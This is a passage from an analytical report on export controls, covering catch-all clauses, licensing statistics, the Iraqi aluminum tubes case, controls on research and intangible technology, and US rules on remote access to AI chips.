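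Rising prices can make the controls look less effective than they are when trade is measured only by spending. By 2024 Russia was spending 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but receiving 13 percent fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. The price had therefore about doubled.

The results also vary by product. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), an earlier edition of the same study, finds that Russia has struggled to replace the advanced chips it used to buy through the Netherlands. Only a few manufacturers make them. Russia has probably lost little of its supply of bearings and optical parts, because it found new sellers in several countries. Imports of computer-controlled machine tools have risen, though at a high price. Controls seem to work best on goods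 with few makers, but catch-all clauses are meant for ordinary goods, which usually have many.

Sometimes pressure on banks worked faster than controls on goods. Russia bought up to $10 million of certain electronics from India in an average month in 2023, but $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July about financing such trade, and purchases fell to $7 million in September.

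The figures have serious gaps. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so researchers rely on its trading partners' reports, and those partners have reasons to hide sales that might bring sanctions. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the goods in 2023, reports nothing at this level of detail. Risinger and colleagues accept that their method undercounts evasion. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

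Imports are also only a partial guide to what Russia can build. American officials say the controls have pushed Russia toward old stockpiles and lower-quality replacements from Iran and North Korea. But these officials run the controls, and trade figures alone can't confirm their claim.

### Do controls buy time or redirect trade?

Supporters of export controls usually say that the controls delay weapons programs. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that even weak enforcement hinders a program. The buyer has to find a dishonest seller, who may not have enough to sell. Spare parts and technical help are hard to get, the program may have to use a more expensive production method, and any illegal deal may expose it.

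Critics reply that controls mostly redirect trade, as American exporters complained in the early 1990s. In Russia's case, some specialists told GAO that once a government identifies and sanctions a supplier, another takes its place.

Export controls did more than redirect trade in Russia and Iraq. Russia's imports fell and it is paying China a large markup, while Iraq ran short of precursors. Critics are right, though, that both countries redirected a great deal of trade and continued to make weapons. Their best example is Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, because the controls seem to have steered the program toward equipment that nobody was watching.

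Pakistan's history offers evidence both for and against the controls' effectiveness. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Pakistan had to abandon its efforts to produce plutonium when foreign assistance ended. But it also enriched uranium, relying heavily on smuggling and theft, and used that uranium to build nuclear weapons.

Time is useful only if something else happens before it runs out. Suppose that in any year there is a probability h that a program will end for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as a war, a settlement or a new government. If controls delay the weapon by d years, the chance that the program ends during the delay is

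1 − (1 − h)ᵈ

If a weapons program has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, a three-year delay gives a 27 percent chance that it never produces a weapon, but only a 3 percent chance if the yearly figure is 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why similar delays can have very different results.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought that refusals had probably helped slow the nuclear programs of Argentina and Brazil until both countries were ready to join the nonproliferation system. It also suggested that, without controls, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can verify that, but if it is even partly right, a delay of a year or two mattered a great deal. North Korea has not changed course as Argentina and Brazil did, and the tubes it lost in 2003 now look like a minor setback.

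The Office of Technology Assessment expected controls to work best against nuclear weapons, because the material for them is difficult and expensive to make. It thought controls could raise the cost of chemical weapons but were unlikely to stop a determined country. It expected them to work least well against biological weapons, because food and drug companies everywhere use the same basic equipment, and small facilities would increasingly be able to produce large amounts of the agents.

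A small program can also afford high prices more easily than a large one. Paying four times the usual price is a heavy burden for Russia, which needs components in enormous quantities, but a laboratory that needs only one machine can pay it and carry on.

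## How often are catch-all controls used, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Britain publishes the number of license refusals that rest on catch-all clauses. In 2025 it refused 508 individual licenses, or 3.6 percent of the applications it finalized, down from 4.6 percent in 2024. According to the UK Government, officials cited the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction in 34 of those refusals and the catch-all for military end uses in 194. The military catch-all, which Britain widened in May 2022, covers unlisted goods for the armed forces, police or security services of countries under an arms embargo. Officials probably use it more because far more sales involve an embargoed country's police or army than a secret program to build weapons of mass destruction.

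| Britain | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals citing the weapons catch-all | 77 | 33 | 34 |
| Refusals citing the military catch-all | 447 | 296 | 194 |
| Letters of concern about a customer | 1,358 | 905 | 1,085 |

Some refusals may be counted in both of the first two rows. In 2025, catch-all clauses played a part in 194 refusals if every refusal under the weapons clause also cited the military clause, or 228 if none did. That is between 38 and 45 percent of all refusals. The true share may be higher, because the government counts refusals under an older part of the military control together with those for arms embargoes.

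Military refusals have fallen steeply since 2023. Exporters may have learned which customers officials will turn down and stopped applying to supply them. Alternatively, officials may have become less strict, or the trade may have moved elsewhere.

Refusals are only a small part of how Britain uses these clauses. Officials issued about five times as many letters of concern as catch-all refusals, and an exporter who receives a letter may drop the sale. Customs officers also stopped 77 shipments of unlisted goods in 2025 because they suspected a military or weapons use, though that figure doesn't separate the two uses either.

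### What the refusal rates count

The British rate of 3.6 percent would be 4.6 percent without the applications for goods that turned out not to need a license. Both figures leave out 1,226 applications for standard licenses that exporters withdrew or officials stopped, for example because the exporter hadn't supplied the information they asked for. That is more than twice the number of refusals, and some exporters may have withdrawn because they expected to be refused.

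The refusal rate depends even more on the choice of denominator in the European Union. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) counts 487 denials in 2024 against 133,470 authorizations and notifications, a refusal rate of about 0.4 percent. But almost 113,000 of those fell under general authorizations, which are standing permissions that an exporter can use after registering or notifying the authorities, so no official has to decide whether to allow the particular sale. The refusal rate is about 2.6 percent when measured against the 18,549 individual licenses that member states issued.

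The Commission's report doesn't show how many of the 487 denials concerned unlisted goods. It lists "other/non-listed items" at €3.2 billion, or 9 percent of the value of individual authorizations. Officials may therefore approve a substantial amount of trade in unlisted goods after reviewing it, but the category also includes other items, so €3.2 billion is at best an upper limit on that trade.

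Britain's 508 refusals include weapons and other military goods, while the 487 for the whole EU cover only dual-use items, so we can't conclude from these figures that Britain is stricter.

### Waiting for a license

Most honest exporters eventually get their license, so their main burden is the wait and the paperwork. In Britain the median standard application took 19 working days in the new online system and 20 in the old one. The government aims to finish 70 percent of applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60. It missed both targets in 2025, and it has met the second only twice since introducing it in 2013. About 1,700 applications took more than 60 working days, or roughly three months.

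Actual waits can be longer than these figures because the clock stops while officials wait for information they have requested, and in the new system it restarts if the exporter amends the application. The government attributes the delays to the change of system and to a growing number of complicated cases. It doesn't report separate times for unlisted goods. Applications for these may well take longer, because officials have to investigate the buyer and can't decide from a technical description alone.

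Nearly one in five standard applications were unnecessary. Some of these exporters had probably misread the control list, and others may have been worried about a customer and wanted an official answer. Either way, they had to prepare and wait on an application they didn't need. In 2025, exporters also sent 27,500 emails to the government's helpline and had to read 34 official notices to keep up with the rules.

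Many companies that hold licenses still make mistakes. In 2025, British inspectors rated 45 percent of the license holders they inspected for the first time either "not fully compliant" or "non-compliant". The figure was 37 percent in routine inspections and 22 percent in return visits to companies that had failed before. The faults ranged from repeated clerical errors to shipping goods that the license didn't cover. Inspectors sent 66 warning letters, and two exporters had a license suspended.

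Inspectors choose sites partly by risk, so these companies aren't typical. But they all knew about export controls and had written conditions to follow. Complying with a catch-all control is harder, because the exporter has to recognize a suspicious customer without a list of forbidden goods to check. Companies did better on return visits, which suggests that they can learn, though they also had good reason to take care after failing an inspection. A British government review that ended in 2025 recommended more guidance for the exporters most affected by the military catch-all.

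### The burden on American companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security reported an average processing time of 38 days for all applications in 2023, but some American exporters report much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed technology companies between January and March 2026. Of those that answered the question about processing times, 56 percent said their applications took more than 180 days on average, twice the 90 days that the regulations allow. More than half of the companies had lost business because of delays, and a fifth were restructuring their operations to avoid certain controlled items. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to officials just to learn an application's status, which puts smaller companies at a disadvantage.

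Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, about two thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and CSIS reached them through trade associations whose members want faster licensing. The survey is good evidence that some large chip companies face very long delays, but it doesn't show how long most exporters wait. Several companies believed that officials had finished reviewing their applications for China and were holding them until the bureau's leaders settled the policy. If so, much of the delay came from political indecision, and a quicker review would not have shortened it.

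Companies also appear to be getting less help with the rules. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), nine of 20 companies complained about the Commerce Department's limited outreach. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training has slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes the same shift from engaging with industry to enforcement, and looks for ways to keep the compliance burden manageable. This combination seems particularly unwise for catch-all controls, because even a large fine can't make exporters report something they don't know to look for.

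*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses export records rather than companies' survey answers to study the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. As intended, American companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods to Russia. But the affected companies also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so such side effects may now reach more companies. However, the study identifies controlled goods by product classification and doesn't isolate the cost of catch-all clauses.

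### Appeals

Exporters who appeal against a refusal in Britain nearly always lose. Officials decided 91 appeals in 2025 and upheld 87 of the refusals. The median appeal took 36 days, down from 106 in 2024.

These results don't show that 96 percent of the refused buyers would have diverted the goods. The official who hears an appeal decides whether the risk was too high, and usually can't find out what the buyer would have done. Suppose officials refuse every buyer who has at least a 10 percent chance of diverting a shipment, and 100 refused buyers each have exactly that chance. About 90 would have used the goods honestly. If all 100 exporters appealed, a competent official would still uphold every refusal, because each one followed the rule.

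An overturned refusal isn't clear proof of a mistake either, since new evidence may have changed the result.

The appeals may not be representative of all refusals. Exporters lodged 91 appeals in 2025, when there were 508 refusals, so most refusals probably went unchallenged. Some exporters may have accepted that officials were right about the customer, while others may have already lost the sale and seen no point in appealing.

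### Iraq's aluminum tubes

A false alarm is hard to confirm because a refused buyer rarely gets the chance to show what the goods were for. The aluminum tubes Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war are an exception, because after the invasion American-led investigators could search Iraq's factories and question its engineers.

In 2000 Iraq's military procurement organization tried to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, traces the order through a trader in Baghdad and a company in Jordan to an Australian supplier and a Chinese factory. An Australian defense official warned the supplier that the tubes might be going to Iraq for military use. When the supplier later asked the Jordanian company about the end use, its owner said the tubes would become car parts in Canada, and a letter from a Canadian firm supported this. Albright telephoned the man who had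 signed the letter and found that he was the owner of the Jordanian company. Jordan seized the first container, which held about 2,000 tubes.

The false letter was a serious red flag, but it wasn't evidence of a nuclear program in particular. UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing the tubes this way whatever they were for, so someone buying rocket parts had as much reason to lie as someone buying centrifuge parts.

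American agencies disagreed about what Iraq wanted the tubes for, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry into why American intelligence on Iraq was wrong. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for a conventional 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department. In October 2002, most of the agencies endorsed a joint estimate that called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear program.

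| Clue | The case for centrifuges | The case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy | Its strength suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen other countries had used it in rockets, and so had Iraq |
| The thickness of the walls | Too thick for a rocket | Iraq's existing rockets had walls of the same thickness |
| The precision Iraq demanded | Greater than a rocket needed | Also odd for a centrifuge, since the tubes would have needed substantial changes |
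| The price, up to $17.50 a tube | High enough to suggest an important project | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The best evidence for rocket use was that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in the rocket, which Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. The Army's experts on conventional weapons nevertheless judged a rocket use highly unlikely, but their two main rocket analysts didn't know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received its report. Their opinion made the CIA more confident. It looked like support from a second group of experts, but it rested partly on not knowing the rocket's dimensions.

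Suppose a rocket maker would almost always order tubes that fit its rocket, while a centrifuge maker would order the same tubes by chance one time in 50. Learning that the tubes matched the rocket should then divide the odds of a nuclear purpose by about 50. An analyst who had been 90 percent sure that the tubes were for centrifuges should have lowered that probability to about 15 percent.

The figure of one in 50 is invented. It would be too low if Iraq had deliberately chosen the rocket's dimensions as a disguise, as some analysts believed. But the former head of Iraq's enrichment program later told investigators that rockets would have made a poor cover story, because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

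The size of the purchases was also a poor match for a centrifuge program. Iraq wanted enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking nuclear weapons had ever run that many.

Iraq's other purchases were harder to interpret. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports that Energy Department experts expected a centrifuge program to be seeking hundreds of thousands of other specific parts, and found no sign of this. But according to the WMD Commission, Iraq was also trying to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, which worried even the Energy Department. Both accounts can be true, because a few general-purpose machines aren't the same as parts for thousands of centrifuges. The department correctly concluded that the tubes weren't for a nuclear program, but wrongly concluded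 that Iraq was probably rebuilding one without them. Even the more careful analysts therefore mistook ordinary purchases for signs of a weapons program.

### Why the mistake lasted

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts gave this too much weight, when they needed to know whether the tubes were better suited to centrifuges than to rockets. Officials applying a catch-all clause can make the same mistake if they infer the buyer's plan from what the product can do.

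The analysts also remembered badly underestimating Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again. So when Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, several of them took this as another sign of deception. If they would also have treated an admission as evidence of a nuclear program, nothing Iraq said could have changed their minds.

In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The first results from one round of a contractor's tests in January 2003 suggested that the tubes were too weak to withstand centrifuge speeds. The contractor then issued a correction that supported the CIA's view, but the Energy Department didn't believe it.

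The agencies settled their joint estimate by majority vote. Albright criticizes this because agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges outnumbered those that had some. A standing committee of nuclear specialists could have examined the tubes, but an official he cites said nobody asked it to.

Albright also suggests that some agencies may have voted with the administration, whose senior officials had already publicly described the tubes as nuclear. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It had much better access to documents and staff than Albright did, but it relied partly on the analysts' own word, and people don't always notice what has influenced them.

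After the war, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had intended the tubes for centrifuges and concluded that rockets were the best explanation. Some details still didn't fit, such as Iraq's demand for very precise imported tubes when, shortly before the war, it was accepting lower-quality ones from its own factories for the same rockets. The investigators attributed this largely to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers under pressure to fix an inaccurate rocket had tightened the specifications without working out why it was inaccurate. An analyst who assumed that every detail of a purchase had a rational purpose would have struggled to guess this.

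Stopping the shipment was still reasonable, because the sanctions prohibited it and the tubes were for weapons. An enforcement agency could have listed the seizure as a success without learning that the CIA had misunderstood the tubes' purpose. The harm came from using the CIA's mistaken conclusion as a central argument for war.

### The exports that nobody stopped

Licensing statistics are even less informative about dangerous exports that officials allowed. Britain issued about 10,500 individual licenses in 2025, and the published figures would be the same whether about ten of these or about a hundred led to a weapons use. The government also doesn't yet publish how much of the licensed goods exporters ship, though it is working with the customs authority on a way to do so.

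Many exporters of unlisted goods never apply for a licence, so even the number of approvals is unknown. If the 77 shipments that British customs officers stopped were half of all the unlisted goods leaving for a forbidden use that year, another 77 got through. If they were one in twenty, almost 1,500 did.

Random checks could narrow this range. If officials visited 300 randomly chosen buyers and found no diversion, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent, assuming the visits would have revealed any diversion. Visits aimed at suspicious buyers should catch more offenders, but they can't be used to estimate the rate among all buyers.

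Even a thorough investigation may not settle what happened in a particular case. The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists purchases that worried the investigators who searched Iraq after the war. They could not determine whether these purchases had violated the sanctions, because they often lacked full specifications or didn't know whether the UN had approved the sale, and pursuing possible breaches was outside their assignment.

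## How have end-use controls been applied to research and computing?

Export controls also cover knowledge, which is harder to track than equipment because a researcher can learn a technique in a foreign laboratory and take it home without leaving a shipping or customs record. Governments have long tried to control such knowledge based on its content and who receives it. Since November 2026 the United States has also limited how much computing power data centers may supply to certain customers without a license.

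### Knowledge as an export

Intangible technology transfer means passing on controlled knowledge through teaching, email, software or collaboration instead of shipping goods. The supplier groups define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, including blueprints and source code. Technical assistance such as training or consulting also counts, so an engineer can export controlled technology without sending anyone a document.

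*Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016), a study from King's College London, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, the skill they gain by doing the work. Explicit knowledge alone is rarely enough to make anything. Even in 3D printing, where the design is a computer file, operators still had to adjust the settings to suit the material and the individual machine.

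China's carbon fiber industry shows how slowly tacit knowledge can build up. China made carbon fiber a priority in 2011, and its firms legally bought foreign equipment, took over foreign companies and hired foreign experts. By 2016 they could make the common industrial grades in quantity, but the better grades only in small batches. They had most of what they needed but still had to learn how to combine it through repeated production. Controls on teaching and collaboration can prolong this stage, but a program with enough time can get through it by trial and error.

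Customs officers can't stop an email at the border, and intelligence agencies don't normally check whether companies follow export rules. Licensing covers transfers a company intends to make, so it does little against theft. Stewart suggests that firms holding controlled files should have to meet an information security standard, as firms that handle credit card details already do.

### Published information and basic research

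Control lists exempt information in the public domain. Once anyone can read a paper, a license requirement burdens honest researchers without keeping the contents from a weapons program. Restricting publication also raises free speech problems. But published information can still help a weapons program, and in practice the exemption also protects information that nobody should have published, because officials can rarely withdraw it once it has spread. Stewart would end the exemption for information closest to a finished weapon and keep it for printed dual-use material.

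The EU exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Most such work has no close connection to weapons, and universities would struggle to collaborate if every foreign partner needed a license. American rules instead generally exempt research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish, provided that the researchers haven't accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons.

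Suppose two laboratories run identical tests on how a metal cracks, one to understand cracking and the other to build a better turbine. The EU exemption covers only the first laboratory. The American exemption could cover both if they plan to publish freely. Neither exemption depends on what someone could do with the results.

The EU definition is also vague, and Stewart found that authorities apply it inconsistently. Reading it narrowly interferes with low-risk collaboration, while reading it broadly can let useful weapons knowledge leave without a license. He proposes using technology readiness levels, a scale NASA developed in the 1970s to judge how close a technology was to use in space. Level 1 means someone has observed the basic principles, level 4 that a component works in the laboratory, level 5 that it works in realistic conditions, and level 9 that the whole system has worked in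 actual use. The research exemption might end at level 4 or 5, or at level 3 for technology whose only use is in weapons.

Exempting work at the lowest technology readiness levels would give researchers a clearer limit, but they would still have to decide which use to measure readiness for. A coating may be at level 9 for saucepans and level 2 for missiles. A university would have to do a great deal of work to check it against every item on the control list. Checking only the intended use would be easier, but officials would again depend on researchers' stated intentions. The exemption could also still allow a weapons program to get help with its early concepts.

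### What the King's College London cases found

Stewart and his colleagues chose their cases to illustrate different kinds of transfer, so the results don't measure how often controls fail. Still, only one of the research and education cases clearly involved listed technology.

| Case | Readiness level | Listed technology? |
|---|---|---|
| British research with Indian nuclear institutes | 1–2 in the overview, 3–5 in the detailed study | No |
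| Norwegian evaluation of nuclear fuel for the Brazilian navy | 7 | No |
| British university research with Chinese aerospace organizations | 1–4 | No |
| An American academic's work with a Chinese student | Not rated | Yes |
| British education of an Iraqi who later worked on biological weapons | Not rated | Not applicable |

The Indian case is the best documented. Britain and India began a joint program of civil nuclear research in 2010, and each contributed £4.7 million. The Indian partners worked on both the civil and non-civil sides of India's nuclear program. *Examining intangible controls Part 2* (Stewart, 2016) describes how British export officials examined each project closely and decided that none needed a license.

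Some of these decisions were easy, such as those on a project about responding to a nuclear accident and another about assessing the sustainability of a fuel cycle. Other projects were closer to the control lists. In one, researchers studied how radiation damages the metal tubes that hold reactor fuel, and Indian scientists were to learn advanced methods of examining the damage. The lists cover certain tubes of this kind and the technology for making them. Officials still considered nearly all the projects too generic to count as technology for a particular listed item.

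That is a reasonable way to read the rules, and nothing in the study shows that the projects helped India build weapons. But officials had to decide whether the research would produce controlled technology before anyone knew the results, and as Stewart points out, the outcome of research is generally unpredictable. That makes research harder to assess than equipment such as a pump, whose capabilities officials already know.

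The readiness scale would not have settled the matter either. Stewart's overview puts the Indian projects at levels 1 and 2, but his detailed study puts the more technical ones between 3 and 5. If the exemption ended at level 4, some projects would need a license under one rating and be exempt under the other. Stewart advocates the scale and his own ratings differ this much, so universities and licensing offices will probably disagree about ratings too.

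Stewart thinks all the rated projects should have been subject to control, partly because this would create records. Countries that have accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection rules report certain nuclear exports and research to it. The agency can compare one country's report of an export with the recipient's declarations, even if the supplier approved the transfer. This is a good argument for recording low-risk research without refusing it, but it is weaker for this program because, as he acknowledges, the cross-check mainly matters when at least one partner is a country without nuclear weapons.

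Brazil is such a country, and its case is harder to dismiss as basic science. The Norwegian work was at level 7, well past the laboratory stage, and the customer was a navy. The technology was still unlisted, and a catch-all clause might not have covered it either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's clause requires a "nuclear explosive activity", and navies can use nuclear fuel to propel submarines, which is a military purpose but not an explosive one.

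In the Chinese case, British universities' work with aerospace organizations raised concern mainly because some of these partners had links to missile programs of concern. The research was unlisted and mostly early-stage, so a reviewer who considered only its content would have had little reason to object.

The one listed case involved an American academic who let a Chinese student see export-controlled information and gave a presentation in China on findings from controlled research. The United States treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export"), even if both are in the same American laboratory. Few other countries have copied the rule, partly because of the paperwork it would create.

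Many countries have catch-all controls on technical assistance, which apply when someone knows, or the government has told them, that their help is for a weapons program. According to Stewart, governments don't use these controls often. The controls are a useful fallback when intelligence reveals a student's or partner's real purpose.

### Screening researchers before they start

An Iraqi scientist whom the press later called "Dr Germ" studied in Britain and then returned home to work on biological weapons. Her education gave her general skills that she could adapt to weapons work, and it would not have required an export license. To prevent this kind of transfer of skills, a government has to review students before admitting them.

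Britain now does this through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the foreign ministry has run since 2007. Foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the scheme before they can get a visa for postgraduate-level work in sensitive subjects, mostly in science and engineering. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. The scheme at first dealt with weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, but it now also covers advanced conventional military technology.

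Officials consider the person and the subject together. Applicants give details of their education, previous work, publications, funding and referees, and submit a statement of the research they plan to do at a particular university. Officials can then approve a chemist with no troubling connections and refuse another who wants to do the same research but works for a missile institute. Because one office handles the applications, it could also notice several people from the same institute applying to do complementary research at different universities, which the universities themselves would be unlikely to notice.

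In 2025 the scheme approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, or about 4.5 percent. That is a little above the refusal rate for British export licenses, though the two are calculated differently. As with refused exports, it is hard to tell how many refusals were mistakes.

Officials issue the certificate for a planned project. They don't routinely see the results, the laboratory notebooks or the next experiment, and they have no regular way to find out what the researcher learns from colleagues on other projects. A researcher whose project changes is supposed to apply for a new certificate, but the researcher or the university has to recognize that the change is large enough. A project can change a lot in small steps without anyone deciding that any one of them requires a new application.

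The scheme also misses some people. In 2016, Stewart described it as one of the most systematic in any country but said it was limited because it mainly covered certain postgraduate courses. Britain extended it to researchers in 2021. Undergraduates on ordinary degrees and exempt nationals still receive much of the same teaching without a check, and a researcher who passes can later work for anyone.

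### Guidance on training AI models

Renting out a computer over the internet raises a similar problem to teaching, because the customer gets something valuable without any goods crossing a border. For years American regulators treated such rentals as outside their rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this position in a January 2009 opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent time on the same chip in another country.

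In May 2025 the bureau issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It explained how the existing catch-all controls could apply to training and did not create a new control on computing power. A supplier may need a license to send advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A license may also be needed if the provider already has the chips and later starts using them this way. Americans may need a license to help with the training, even if they supply no chips.

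The guidance sets no minimum model size, so in principle it covers a small model trained for a weapons laboratory. But it applies only if the supplier knows the model's purpose, and a cloud provider often knows little about a training run beyond how many chips it uses and who pays for them. Some models also have no single purpose when training begins. A company may train a general model to write software and answer questions, then let a military laboratory use it a year later.

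### The remote-access rule

The newer American rule depends much less on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

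"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). For a single chip, this measure is roughly

trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each number it processes

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

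The limit applies to the total computing power that a data center supplies to those companies. Operators also have to add up the power from linked data centers, which are networked to share work and data as one system. Suppose a company in Norway has two linked sites and supplies Chinese customers with the equivalent of 400 H100s from each. Each site provides about 6.3 million units, but the total is about 12.7 million, so the rule applies. If the sites were not linked, neither would reach the limit.

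As the rule is worded, an exporter who knows that the Norwegian sites are over the threshold needs a license to send them even ten more chips, including chips that will serve a Norwegian hospital. The rule can also apply when no chips are shipped. If the operator starts with 700 H100s for Chinese customers and later gives them another 100 that were already in the building, it passes the threshold and needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already above the threshold when the bureau published the rule have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.

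Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Because the rule covers indirect access, a data center can't safely check only the company that signs the contract, which may resell the computing power. As with other American controls, the license requirement can apply even when a supplier isn't certain. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

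Tracing owners was also the main difficulty with the suspended Affiliates Rule. A data center has some advantages over an exporter of machine parts, since it has a continuing relationship with its customers and can measure how much computing they use. But it still has to identify their parent companies, and its own records would not show what the same customers rent from unrelated data centers.

Purpose still matters in one case, because the license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these less of a threat to national security. To rely on this exemption, a data center will presumably need some evidence of what its customer is running. The customer's word is weak evidence, for the same reason that a signed end-use statement is.

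The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. This licensing requirement is a more traditional control because it depends on where the chips go.

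### Objections and the official case

Cloud companies have an understandable complaint about timing, because they built some of their data centers while official opinions treated remote access as outside the export rules. They now have until February 17, 2027 to get a license for services above the threshold, or they risk restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. The firm also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, because so much depends on them.

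The government also put the rule into force before asking for public comments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows it to skip the usual notice. The chip industry's American trade association had already objected to a lack of formal consultation on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It also argued that officials had relied on inaccurate data and that the rule risked weakening American leadership (SIA, 2025). The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals it.

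The rule's authorship is also in question. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau didn't write. The officials who will have to judge the applications may not have chosen the threshold, though this doesn't make the rule a bad one.

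Early figures suggest that the cost could be large. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the research firm of that name has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule appeared. Some of the delayed business may resume once companies have licenses, so the total doesn't yet measure lost sales. The firm also expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and use data centers abroad mainly to run them. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, where a rule about foreign data centers can't easily affect their use.

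In its interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the remote-access control a "logical extension" of existing rules, since these companies already needed a license to receive the same chips directly. It argues that computing power on this scale can train or run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and espionage, wherever the chips are. It says recommender systems are exempt because they don't pose the same threat. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and would normally answer them in a final rule.

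The argument about consistency is strong. If a government has good reason to stop a company from buying a thousand chips, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same thousand in a neighboring country. The argument about weapons is a weaker justification for this threshold. The leading AI companies train their models on many times more than 760 H100s, so the rule will also affect Chinese firms that rent computing power for ordinary business. A specialized scientific model may need much less than the threshold, and then the remote-access rule wouldn't apply. The government would have to rely on the May 2025 guidance, which works only if the supplier knows what the model is for.

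## Which features carry over to experiments proposed by AI?

The remote-access rule partly resembles the review of an experiment sequence, because a data center has to track a running total instead of judging each sale separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes such restrictions as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how computing power accumulates and how customers use it over time. A reviewer of experiments would also have to judge what each result adds to the earlier ones.

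### Proposals that borrow from export control

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) comes closest to applying catch-all clauses to automated research. A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet. The customer designs an experiment in the lab's software and may send samples. Robots then run the experiment, often while the customer watches the data arrive and adjusts the instructions.

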